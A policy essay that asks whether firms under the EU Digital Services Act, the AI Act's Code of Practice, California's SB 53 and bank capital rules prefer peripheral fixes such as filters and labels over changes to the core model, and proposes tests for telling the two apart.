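# When regulated firms choose their own mitigations, do they avoid changing the core model?

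## What the laws require and what they leave to the firm

Management-based regulation requires a firm to study the risks of its own activity and plan how to control them, but leaves most of the plan's content to the firm. Regulators have long used it for meat and chemical plants. More recently, the European Union and California have applied it to the largest online platforms and to the developers of the most capable AI models. Bank rules also contain a version of it.

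A firm under such a rule can make a core change, which alters the system that produces the risky outputs, for example by retraining a language model or changing the formula a social network uses to rank posts. It can also make a peripheral fix, such as a warning label, an output filter or a setting for users, which leaves that system as it was. Whether firms avoid core changes when they have the choice depends on how much choice the laws actually give them.

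### Rules about planning

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sorted rules by the stage at which the regulator intervenes in a firm's work. A technology-based rule applies when the firm acts, and specifies the equipment it must install or the steps it must follow. A performance-based rule sets a standard for the output, such as a cap on the amount of a pollutant leaving a chimney, and lets the firm choose how to meet it. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage. It requires the firm to identify hazards, decide on measures, monitor them and correct problems, but does not prescribe a technology or a result.

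In 1996, for example, the US Department of Agriculture issued rules for meat and poultry plants under the name Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A plant must chart its production and assess the hazards at every stage. It must find the points at which it can remove or reduce a hazard, set its own limit for each point, and state how often it will check. If a check shows a breach, the plant must find and eliminate the cause and keep the affected product off the market. Inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples, but the plant does not need their approval before it starts. Official guides give examples of hazards and responses, but plants don't have to follow them.

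Coglianese and Lazer expect this approach to work well where firms differ greatly and where regulators find the results hard to monitor. Online platforms and AI models meet both conditions, because no two feeds work alike and there is no agreed way to measure damage to civic debate. The firm also knows more than the regulator about its own risks, and its staff may accept rules they wrote themselves more readily than rules from outside.

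Coglianese and Lazer assume in a footnote that firms will build the cheapest available solutions into their plans, so a management-based rule that works should also be cost-effective. This is an advantage as long as the cheap solution reduces the risk. But where the regulator cannot easily measure results, it may struggle to tell from a plan whether a cheap measure works.

### How a recommender system and a language model are built

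A recommender system decides which items a user sees and in what order. A large platform holds far more items than anyone could look at, so the work goes in stages. A fast, rough search pulls some hundreds or thousands of candidates out of the full stock, such as posts from accounts the user follows or videos like those the user has watched. A statistical model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this user is to click on it, comment on it, share it or hide it. A ranking formula combines the estimates into one score, often a weighted sum:

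score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) − w₄ × P(hide)

The feed shows the highest scores first, usually after some final rules have taken out duplicates and barred items.

The model's *parameters* are the numbers inside it that determine its estimates. A training program sets them by comparing the model's estimates with records of what users did and adjusting the parameters bit by bit to reduce the error. The quantity that training pushes up or down, here the error, is the *objective*. In a system of this kind, people can choose the weights in the ranking formula directly, and a small change can reorder a feed. Suppose a click counts 1 and a comment 10. A post with a 30% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.40, while a more provocative post, with 10% and 5%, scores 0.60 and ranks higher. Cutting the weight on comments to 2 changes the scores to 0.32 and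 0.20, so the less provocative post now ranks higher without any retraining.

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Initial training uses a vast body of text, adjusting the model's parameters to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. The resulting model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Developers make it a good one through *post-training*, which changes the parameters further. They train the model on examples of good answers, then typically use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or other models grade them, and training makes the highly graded kind more likely.

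An AI product includes more than the model. Developers add written instructions to each conversation, connect the model to tools such as web search, and often run a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, makes much the same distinction between the model and what is added around it. The report groups together methods that change a model's weights (its learned parameters) or its training process, such as filtering the training data or removing specific knowledge after training. Training a model to refuse certain requests falls under "behavioral alignment". Content filters and classifiers, which detect problematic use and intervene, form a separate category.

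### The Digital Services Act, step by step

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission formally designates each such service, and the duties apply four months after it notifies the firm. They have applied to the first designated services since 2023. Designations in August 2026 brought the total to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

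Under Article 34, in the text that the Council of the EU adopted in 2022, the firm must first identify the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. They fall into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, among them free expression, privacy and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
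- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The firm must repeat the risk assessment every year, and also before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Article 34(2) requires it to look beyond what users post and examine whether and how its recommender systems, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising systems and data practices influence each risk. The assessment must therefore cover the core model.

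The firm then rates the risks it has found by severity and probability. The recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the law, suggest that the firm could consider how many people a harm might reach, whether the harm is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. The DSA sets no rating scale and no level below which a risk is acceptable.

The firm then chooses its mitigation measures, which Article 35(1) requires to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and fitted to the specific risks the firm identified. The article lists measures that the firm "may include, where applicable".

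| Point in Article 35(1) | Measure, in short |
|---|---|
| (a) | Adapt the design, features or functioning of the service, including its interface |
| (b) | Adapt the terms and conditions and their enforcement |
| (c) | Adapt content moderation, including the speed and quality of handling notices |
| (d) | Test and adapt algorithmic systems, including recommender systems |
| (e) | Adapt advertising systems, or limit and adjust how advertisements appear |
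| (f) | Strengthen internal processes, testing, documentation or supervision |
| (g) | Start or adjust cooperation with trusted flaggers, bodies whose notices get priority, and apply the decisions of out-of-court dispute bodies |
| (h) | Start or adjust cooperation with other firms through codes of conduct and crisis protocols |
| (i) | Raise awareness and give users more information through the interface |
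| (j) | Protect children, with age verification and parental controls among the means |
| (k) | Mark deepfakes prominently and let users flag them |

The Article lists adapting a recommender system at point (d), between content moderation and advertising, and lists awareness measures, parental controls and labels a few lines later. It does not rank these measures, whereas EU machinery law, for instance, puts safe design ahead of guards and warnings. Point (a) is also broad, because "adapting the design, features or functioning" can mean rebuilding a feed or adding one button.

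Legal pressure for a core change therefore has to come from the three adjectives. A label that does not reduce the risk is not effective, so the firm needs another measure. Proportionality can weigh against a core change, because recital 86 ties it to the firm's economic capacity and to the need to avoid unnecessary restrictions on the use of the service. This gives a firm grounds to argue against an expensive redesign. In the Council of the EU text, recital 88 comes closest to favouring core changes. Under it, firms should test their algorithmic systems and adapt them "where necessary", and may need to correct the criteria behind their recommendations. Recitals guide interpretation but impose no duty of their own.

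Article 36 lets the Commission order a platform to act during a crisis such as a war or a pandemic, but even then paragraph 5 leaves the choice of specific measures to the provider. If the Commission finds the measures ineffective or disproportionate, it may require the provider to review them. Article 38 does, however, require a very large platform to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user. The platform can keep its existing default and offer this version as an option for users who look for it.

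After choosing its mitigations, the firm must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and adds recommendations unless the opinion is "positive". The firm then has a month to report how it will carry them out. It may decline to follow a recommendation if it explains why and describes any alternative measures it has taken. An auditor could therefore recommend that a platform retrain its ranking model, but could not require it.

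Finally, within three months of receiving the audit report, the firm must publish the results of its risk assessment, its mitigation measures, the audit report and its reply to the auditor. It may remove confidential information from the public versions, but the Commission and the national regulator receive the full ones. These regulators may also require the firm to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithmic systems, and vetted researchers can apply for data to judge whether the mitigations work. The board of national regulators must also publish a yearly survey of recurrent risks and good practice. The first appeared on 18 November 2025, according to *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, a notice from UKE, the Polish communications regulator.

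The firm chooses its own measures, but the Commission can later find them inadequate and fine the firm up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### A language model under the Digital Services Act

Until 2026, Articles 34 and 35 applied to social networks, marketplaces, app stores and conventional search engines. That year they also came to cover a product built on a language model. The European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

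It is unsettled how far the DSA's obligations reach into the model. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but many conversations never involve a web search. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say there is a case that the chat function is one of the "related systems" in Article 34(1). They contend that even if it is not, the risk assessment covers the model's design, from its training data to the ranking of its output, because that design affects the information users receive. On that reading, OpenAI must examine its core model when it assesses risk, but it could still respond under Article 35 with a label or a filter if it could show that the measure was effective.

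### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act regulates the model more directly. Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. By default, this includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also report serious incidents, keep the model secure against theft and attack, and assess and mitigate systemic risks, but Article 55 doesn't list any mitigations.

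The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission released in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a cycle in which the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safety or security mitigations and repeats the cycle. It must complete this process before the model goes on the market. The developer itself defines the risk tiers and the criteria for an acceptable risk, and describes the mitigations each tier calls for. It must justify all of these and give an unredacted copy to the EU's AI Office, the Commission department that supervises such models.

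Measure 5.1 of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), requires measures to be "appropriate along the entire model lifecycle". The law firm BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists examples that include filtering and cleaning the training data, changing the model's behaviour, releasing access in stages, and giving other companies tools to reduce the risk. The examples again include both core changes and peripheral fixes. The Code is stricter than the DSA in one respect, since Samwald and colleagues write that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. But they also want developers to get credit for achieving equal or better safety by more efficient means, so a more efficient filter that performs as well as retraining would be acceptable.

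Signing the Code is voluntary, and a developer may demonstrate compliance in another way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer objected that the Code went far beyond the Act, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

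The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can request information and access to a model, require risk mitigation measures, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It still prefers to talk with the developer first, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The developer can therefore choose its own mitigations first, but the Commission may then require others. The Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, will apply from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

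### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) leaves more to the developer than either EU law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. These are roughly risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its assessments of these risks.

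The statute does not require the framework to include any particular mitigation, and no official approves the framework in advance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a firm's failure to follow its own published framework. This makes a promise to retrain a model riskier to publish than a vaguer promise to apply "appropriate safeguards".

### Banks and their internal models

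Bank supervisors leave firms less freedom. A bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' capital, so that losses fall on them before they reach depositors, and riskier loans require more capital. Under the international Basel framework, a bank can measure this risk with fixed weights set by regulators, or it can ask to use internal models, its own statistical models of how borrowers behave. These estimate, for instance, how likely a borrower is to default and what share of the loan the bank would then lose. The bank designs the models, but it needs the supervisor's approval before using them to calculate its capital, and the supervisor can later demand corrections or more capital. The 2017 revision of the framework also limits how far internal models can reduce the capital requirement. Once the limit is fully phased in, the risk-weighted total from which the bank derives its requirement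 may not fall below 72.5% of what the regulators' weights would give. In the EU, a bank needs permission again for any material change to an approved model, so changing the core model requires a new approval procedure even when the bank wants the change.

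## What counts as changing the core model

The DSA and the AI Act's Code of Practice list measures that change a model alongside measures that work around it, without marking which is which. The usual catalogues of safety measures don't separate them either. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) has a category called "model safety engineering", for methods and safeguards that constrain a model's behaviour and protect it against exploitation. Both retraining a model and putting a filter in front of it would fit that description. According to *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), the taxonomy draws on 831 measures from 13 earlier frameworks and groups them by the stage of a system's life when they apply and by whether they address human or organisational behaviour. For online platforms, the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) has headings for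 terms and conditions, content moderation, safety by design and user empowerment. Safety by design could include both a new ranking formula and a new pop-up.

Finding out how often firms change their core models requires a definition of such a change and a way to apply it to each measure. Counting the entries under headings like these would not show how often it happens.

### The core model and what lies outside it

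The *core model* is the model or ranking system that produces the outputs at issue, together with its training data, objective and learned parameters. A *core change* alters any of these or the ranking logic, meaning the rules that turn a model's estimates into the scores used to order a feed. A *peripheral fix* leaves all of these unchanged and acts on the core model's inputs, its outputs, or who may use it and how.

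A large platform runs many models, and which one is the core model depends on the risk. If the risk is that a feed steers teenagers towards dieting videos, the core model is the system that ranks the feed, and retraining the platform's spam detector does not count as changing the core model. The spam detector would be the core model if the risk were that it wrongly blocks posts in Polish.

This definition is broader than the one Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no consistent boundary between an AI model and the system around it. In their definition, a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, which specifies how those parameters combine to produce an output. They also place training data within the model's scope, because the data shape the parameters,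 but they assign written instructions and searchable databases to the surrounding system.

Sun and colleagues wrote their definition for language models and similar neural networks, so it doesn't fit a feed well. On a strict reading, a ranking formula with hand-set weights is not part of the model, even though it determines the order of the feed. A platform could then rewrite the whole formula without making a core change. Counting the ranking logic as part of the core model avoids that result.

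A firm can also answer a complaint about its core model with a peripheral fix. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, partly because it found that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train the underlying model. Sun and colleagues recount that the service returned after OpenAI added transparency measures and ways for users to exercise their rights. OpenAI did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated the personal data it had trained on.

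Infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications belong to a product's *basic design*, the standing features that sit outside the model. Infinite scroll loads more posts when the user nears the bottom of the page, but it doesn't determine which posts. A platform could replace it with numbered pages without changing any of the model's parameters. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) uses the phrase more broadly. Its suggested changes to TikTok's "basic design" include adapting the recommender system as well as disabling infinite scroll over time. In the narrower sense used here, disabling infinite scroll is a change to basic design, but adapting the recommender system is a core change.

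Finally, a firm can change its *business model*, the way it earns money, for example by replacing advertising with subscriptions. Isola (2026) points out in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* that longer use of a platform funded by advertising means more ads and more data for targeting them. Subscriptions would weaken that link between use and revenue, but they need not change the feed, because a subscription service might still rank posts by predicted engagement in the hope that heavy users renew.

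Separating these layers helps show what firms choose, because a firm can change each one without the others and may lose far more revenue from one change than from another. Isola would probably resist the separation, since she treats addictive design as a property of the whole service, in which interface features, user data and algorithms work together. That is a fair account of how the harm arises, as infinite scroll is much less absorbing when the next post is dull.

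### Three tests

Under the *removal test*, a measure is probably peripheral if the firm could remove it, and change nothing else, without affecting how the system behaves. For example, removing a warning label from a post doesn't change how the ranking system works.

This test fails on core changes that are easy to undo. Platforms often adjust the weights in their ranking formulas, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* An engineer can restore an earlier weight and get the old feed back, but until then the platform ranks posts by a different standard. Some changes to language models are just as easy to reverse. A developer can train a small add-on, called an adapter, and attach it to a model whose own parameters stay fixed. Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model, because it adjusts the model's parameters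 and has no use alone, yet detaching it restores the old behaviour.

The removal test can also make a peripheral fix look like a core change. A recommender system learns from what users do, so if a filter hides certain posts for a year, the ranking model trains on a year of clicks from the filtered feed. Switching the filter off will not restore the earlier model.

Under the *objective test*, a mitigation changes the core model if it changes the quantity that training or tuning maximises. In a feed, there are two such quantities, the accuracy of the model's predictions and the final score that sets the order. A change to either counts, so cutting the weight on comments in the final score is a core change even if the firm never retrains the model.

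The objective test misses changes to data. A developer can delete every document about nerve agents from its training set and still train the model to predict the next token. The test also doesn't measure how much a change matters. If the posts people watch longest are also the ones they click on and share, removing watch time from the formula changes the objective but has little effect on which posts it picks.

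Under the *parameter test*, a firm has changed the core model if the learned parameters or the training data have changed. This test covers the deleted documents but misses ranking weights that people set by hand. It also includes too much, because many recommender systems retrain regularly on new records of user behaviour, which changes their parameters even when nobody is trying to reduce a risk. For a claim about mitigation, only changes that a firm makes to reduce the risk should count.

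The amount of retraining also doesn't determine how much a model has changed. European Commission guidelines suggest that someone who modifies a general-purpose model may have created a new one if the modification uses a third of the original training compute. Sun and colleagues doubt that compute tracks the differences that matter, because brief retraining can remove a model's safeguards, while a much larger update might have less effect on what the model does.

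A measure is a core change if it meets either the objective test or the parameter test. The removal test is useful for a quick first look but should not override the other two. None of the three tests separates a peripheral fix from a change to basic design, since both leave the core model alone. To tell those two apart, it is enough to check whether the firm added something alongside the product, such as a reminder to take a break, or changed one of its existing features.

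### Eight hard cases

| Measure | Same behaviour if removed? | Objective changed? | Parameters or training data changed? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on repeated topics, placed after ranking | Yes | No | No | Peripheral fix, but borderline |
| Removing watch time from the ranking objective | Yes, if only a weight changed | Yes | Not necessarily | Core change |
| System prompt (standing written instructions to a language model) | Yes | No | No | Peripheral fix |
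| Post-training a language model to refuse | No | Yes | Yes | Core change |
| Filtering hazardous material from training data | No | No | Yes | Core change |
| Classifier that sends some requests to a weaker model | Yes | No | Not in the main model | Peripheral fix |
| Bank overlay | Yes | No | No | Peripheral fix |
| Switching autoplay off by default | Yes | No | No | Change to basic design |

The tests conflict on watch time. In the code that X (2026) published for its For You feed, a model predicts the probability of 15 actions for each post, from liking and replying to blocking the author. One of them is "dwell", which means lingering on the post. X could stop dwell from affecting the order of posts simply by setting its weight in the ranking formula to zero. The model would still predict dwell with the same parameters, and X could reverse the change just as easily. It would still be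 a core change, because the feed would be maximising something else.

Filtering training data also produces a conflict, this time because the objective stays the same. The developer still trains the model to predict the next token, but leaving out some of the text results in different parameters. To undo this, the developer would have to retrain the model with that text included. The objective test is therefore unsuitable for measures that work through data.

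The cap on repeated topics looks peripheral on every test, but only because the engineers put it after the ranking system. Suppose a feed has room for three posts. The ranking system gives three dieting posts scores of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.56, and a football post 0.40. Without a cap, the user sees only the dieting posts. A rule that runs after ranking and allows two posts per topic replaces the third dieting post with the football post.

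Suppose the engineers instead put a penalty into the score, multiplying the second post on a topic by 0.8 and the third by 0.64. The dieting posts now score 0.60, 0.46 and 0.36, so football takes third place and the user sees the same three posts in the same order. The penalty is part of the ranking logic, so adding it is a core change. X's code has a similar step that lowers the scores of repeated authors after the weighted sum and before the final selection. Since users can't tell a cap from a penalty, a diversity rule is weak evidence about whether a firm avoided changing its core model, unless the firm discloses how it built the rule.

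A system prompt is peripheral to the core model, even though it can change a product's behaviour a great deal. Sun and colleagues describe the case of AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot app that ran on another company's language model. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted its two developers of producing obscene material for profit. They had argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in the model. The court looked instead at how they had modified the system prompt, configured the safety limits and designed the interaction, none of which required changing the underlying model.

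Post-training a language model to refuse harmful requests changes the core model, but the change can be shallow. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training modifies surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capabilities in place. Further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens, can undo it. A measure's location in the system is therefore not a reliable sign of its strength.

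Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, come close to linking the two. They sort AI mitigations into data, model, system and ecosystem levels, and the first two correspond roughly to core changes. They order these levels on the safety engineering principle that protection built into a product is likely to last, while guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. But they also report that attackers can easily recover capabilities a developer has tried to make a model unlearn, and they ask how well the principle applies to AI.

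Adding the classifier in the table does not seem to change the core model, even though the classifier is itself a trained model. Sun and colleagues allow that a trained filter could sometimes count as part of a model. Under their rule for combined parts, trained components form one model when they produce a single result together and cannot do so alone. The classifier can route requests without the main model, and the main model answers the remaining requests as before.

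The last two cases are simpler. If a bank's model estimates losses of €100 million and the bank adds €15 million because it expects a downturn that the model's data don't reflect, the model still produces €100 million. With autoplay off, the next video doesn't play until the user taps it, but the ranking model has still chosen it. The ranking model will later train on the behaviour of people who use the product without autoplay, so its parameters will drift as a by-product of the design change.

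### Where a measure acts and whom it covers

A measure's location and its coverage are separate questions. *Location* is where in the system the measure acts. *Coverage* is whether it applies to everyone by default, to some group, or only to users who turn it on. People often confuse the two when they treat a user control as the opposite of a core change. With TikTok's screen-time tool, coverage varies while location stays the same. Isola reports that the tool's 60-minute daily setting is on by default for minors and optional for adults.

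A core change can also be optional, as with the feeds without profiling that the DSA requires. Szymielewicz (2026), in *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, writes that all the very large platforms have built such feeds but none makes them the default. Few users choose them, and many of those who do switch back. Szymielewicz works for Panoptykon, a group that campaigns for different recommender systems, and she blames the low take-up partly on the poor quality of the alternatives. The ranking logic changes only for users who switch, so an optional feed is poor evidence that a platform is willing to change its core model, especially when the law requires the option.

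Ignoring coverage can also distort a comparison of effects. If the users who have a measure are typical of all users, then roughly:

total reduction in harm = share of users covered × reduction for each covered user

If a redesigned feed halves a user's exposure to harmful posts but only 2% of users turn it on, total exposure falls by 1%. A filter that removes a tenth of the harmful posts for everyone reduces total exposure by 10%. The redesigned feed does five times as much for each person who uses it, so comparing only the totals could wrongly suggest that filters work better than redesigned feeds. The error can also run the other way. A screen-time tool that users must find for themselves will look weak beside a change to everyone's feed, partly because the tool is optional. A fair comparison uses measures with the same coverage, or at least reports take-up separately.

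### What would show avoidance

To say that a firm *avoids* core changes is to say something about its reasons. A firm that chose a filter because the filter worked better has not avoided anything. Avoidance requires all of the following:

- The firm knew of a core change it could make.
- From what the firm knew at the time, that change would have reduced the risk at least about as much as the peripheral fix.
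- The firm rejected the change because of its cost to the firm, such as lost revenue, engineering time or a delayed launch.

Avoidance in this sense need not be illegal or even unreasonable. If two measures work equally well, Coglianese and Lazer expect firms under management-based regulation to pick the cheaper one, and the DSA's proportionality requirement leaves some room for that. The public has more reason to worry when changing the core model would have worked better.

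The easiest condition to establish is that the firm knew about the core option, because it may already have used it. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook made 63 temporary emergency changes to its news feed, Szymielewicz writes. Some pushed down posts likely to contain hate speech or that matched keywords about voter fraud. Facebook therefore knew that it could alter its ranking quickly. But outsiders still know little about what it changed or what effect the changes had, so the episode does not show that the core option was better.

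The best evidence on the effects of a core change and a peripheral fix would be an experiment in which a firm randomly assigned users to get the core change, the peripheral fix, or neither, and measured the same harm in all three groups. The best evidence of the firm's reasons would be records from the time of the decision, such as minutes in which managers rejected a change because it reduced time spent on the app, or a standing rule against launching anything that did.

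Published risk reports seldom contain this. *Reasonable, proportionate and effective?* (2025), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, examined the risk assessments and audits available under the DSA. It found that many firms treat the 11 measures in Article 35 as a checklist and conclude that they comply, without explaining how they assessed the measures. Most auditors checked the firm's process but not the substance. Regulators can look beyond published reports, as the Commission did in the TikTok case when it also used internal data and documents.

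Firms may have good reasons to prefer a peripheral fix. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers rely more on measures applied after release than on attempts to remove a model's capabilities, because they can implement and assess such measures more reliably. It also warns that removing all the biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon would make a model much less useful for vaccine research. This would harm users first, but a firm that loses users also loses revenue, so harm to users and harm to the firm can be hard to separate. The Forum is an industry body, so its account of its members' motives needs checking against their internal records.

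Concern for free expression can favour either changing a platform's ranking or leaving it alone. The Oversight Board argues that firms should use the least intrusive means that will achieve the aim. A warning screen on one post may restrict speech less than a ranking change that demotes a whole subject. But the Board also regards limiting a post's reach as less intrusive than removing it, and by that reasoning a ranking change can be better than a takedown.

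Timing also matters. A firm can add a filter within days as a stopgap while it retrains the model over several months. The filter starts to look like avoidance if the firm drops the retraining without a technical reason.

A long record of peripheral fixes can show that a firm prefers them, but establishing avoidance requires evidence about the alternatives. Counting fixes can also mislead, because one change to a ranking formula may affect more people than twenty optional settings. The standard has a gap that favours firms that never test a core change. Such a firm will have no record showing that the change would have worked, so it will not meet the second condition, even if it skipped the test because it did not want to know the answer.

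## Why a firm would choose a peripheral fix, premise by premise

The expectation that firms will avoid core changes rests on an economic argument:

1. A core change costs the firm more than a peripheral fix, in lost revenue, lost capability, delay, or renewed testing and approval.
2. The law leaves the choice of measure to the firm.
3. Regulators and auditors can check that a measure exists more easily than they can check that it works.
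4. The firm picks the cheapest measure that is likely to pass.

Therefore, firms that choose their own mitigations will favour peripheral fixes.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If core changes were cheaper, a firm watching its costs would make them. If the law prescribed a core change, the firm's preferences would matter much less. If regulators could measure the remaining harm accurately, a cheap fix that did little would not pass. And a firm that cared mostly about the harm might pay for the better fix even if it didn't have to. The argument describes a tendency, so one firm retraining its model doesn't refute it, but core changes should be more common wherever one of the premises fails.

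### Premise 1: core changes cost more

Suppose a platform earns €20 billion a year from advertising, roughly in proportion to the time people spend on it. A ranking change that cuts that time by 2% would reduce its revenue by about €400 million a year, even if an engineer can make the change in an afternoon. Putting warning labels on some posts might cost a few million. An AI developer may lose capability, since a model trained without hazardous biology is also less useful to paying biologists. If it retrains a model, it also has to repeat the safety tests, which can delay a launch while rivals sell their own models. A bank that makes a material change to an approved internal model has to get its supervisor's approval again.

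The premise isn't true of every measure. A safeguard classifier runs on every request for as long as the product exists, and it turns away some legitimate customers. If it costs €30 million a year and retraining would cost €100 million once, the classifier costs more in total by the end of the fourth year. Some core changes also please users. Ranking spam lower probably makes people stay longer, which benefits the platform. The premise is strongest where the harm and the revenue come from the same behaviour, as when the posts that keep teenagers awake also bring in advertising revenue.

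Cost also depends on when the firm makes the change. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller's final report on a research project that ended in 2006, describes how US chlorine makers moved to a cleaner production technology called the membrane cell. The researchers followed individual plants from 1976 to 2001. Most of the shift came from new plants that started with membrane cells and old plants that closed. Few existing plants converted. Environmental regulation didn't lead more of them to convert, but it did speed up closures by reducing demand for chlorine.

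A core change is therefore likely to be much cheaper in a system the firm is about to build than in one already running. AI developers replace their models far more often than chemical companies replace their plants. A developer might put a filter on its current model and wait until the next one to change the training data. This would look like avoidance to anyone who examined only the first model.

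### Premise 2: the law leaves the choice open

The premise that firms choose their own mitigations holds well for a firm's first choice but less well after that. The DSA, the AI Act and SB 53 all let the firm pick its measures first, but the European Commission can later find a platform's measures inadequate or require an AI developer to do more. A firm that expects the regulator to insist on a redesign eventually might as well start with one.

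Even that firm has a reason to wait, because it keeps the revenue from the old design while it waits and the regulator may never open a case. The firm also learns something about what the regulator will accept by making a cheap first attempt.

In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, a 2023 comparison of US and EU laws and proposals, Kaminski observes that risk regulation such as this usually assumes a technology will be used and tries to repair it. It seldom considers whether the technology should be deployed at all. That makes a weak repair less dangerous for the firm, although it doesn't favour filters over retraining, since both are repairs. A developer that stood to lose a whole product would have a much stronger reason to retrain than one that expected a request for a better filter.

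Kaminski also warns that lighter forms of AI risk regulation lack the feedback that tort law provides by letting injured people sue firms for damages. Attempts to make the rules more responsive can give the industry influence over them. If regulators judge each firm by what other firms do, the cheapest common practice may become the accepted standard, even if the law still leaves firms free to choose.

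### Premise 3: a measure's existence is easier to check than its effect

A regulator can confirm that a warning label exists by opening the app. To find out whether the label reduces harm, the regulator needs to know what users would have done without it. That takes an experiment or a careful statistical comparison, usually with data that only the firm holds.

Much of the support for this premise comes from research on how employers respond to the law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but specified little about what an employer had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to trace when they set up equal opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules. She argued that employers respond to a vague law with *symbolic compliance*, creating visible signs that they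 take the law seriously while leaving managers most of their freedom.

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) later examined how courts treated these structures, using about a thousand federal rulings on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over those years, judges became more likely to treat the presence of a grievance procedure or an anti-discrimination policy as a sign of fair treatment, without asking whether it worked, so employers had in effect helped to define what the law required of them. Something similar could happen under the DSA if auditors came to expect a certain set of labels and controls because every platform had them.

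The 1992 survey records when employers introduced the offices and rules, but it doesn't measure whether discrimination fell. An office that an employer created for show can still do some good if its staff take the job seriously. The research is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders accept visible measures than that those measures fail.

*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) goes further. US law often reduces a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance programme, such as a code of conduct with training and monitoring. Under the 2001 federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, a programme qualified if the company had designed and enforced it well enough that it would generally prevent and detect crime. Missing the crime before the court did not by itself disqualify it. The court therefore had to judge whether a programme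 that had just failed usually worked, and it could check the code of conduct and the training records but not how many crimes the programme had prevented.

A company that profits from misconduct can copy the outward features of a good compliance programme and claim the reduced penalty. Krawiec calls this *cosmetic compliance*. She finds little evidence that compliance programmes reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they don't. One source she cites put US spending on diversity training at $200 million to $300 million a year, with mixed results or outright failure. She also thinks honest companies waste money on programmes they don't need, because they have to add them to avoid harsh treatment when an employee breaks the law.

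Krawiec accepts that most managers probably want to prevent violations. Her evidence also concerns the conduct of employees rather than the behaviour of a technical system. A regulator can send a thousand dangerous requests to a chatbot and count how many it answers. No comparable test exists for a code of ethics, or for the effect of a feed on civic debate. So premise 3 is much weaker for a chatbot's bomb-making instructions than for a feed's effects on elections.

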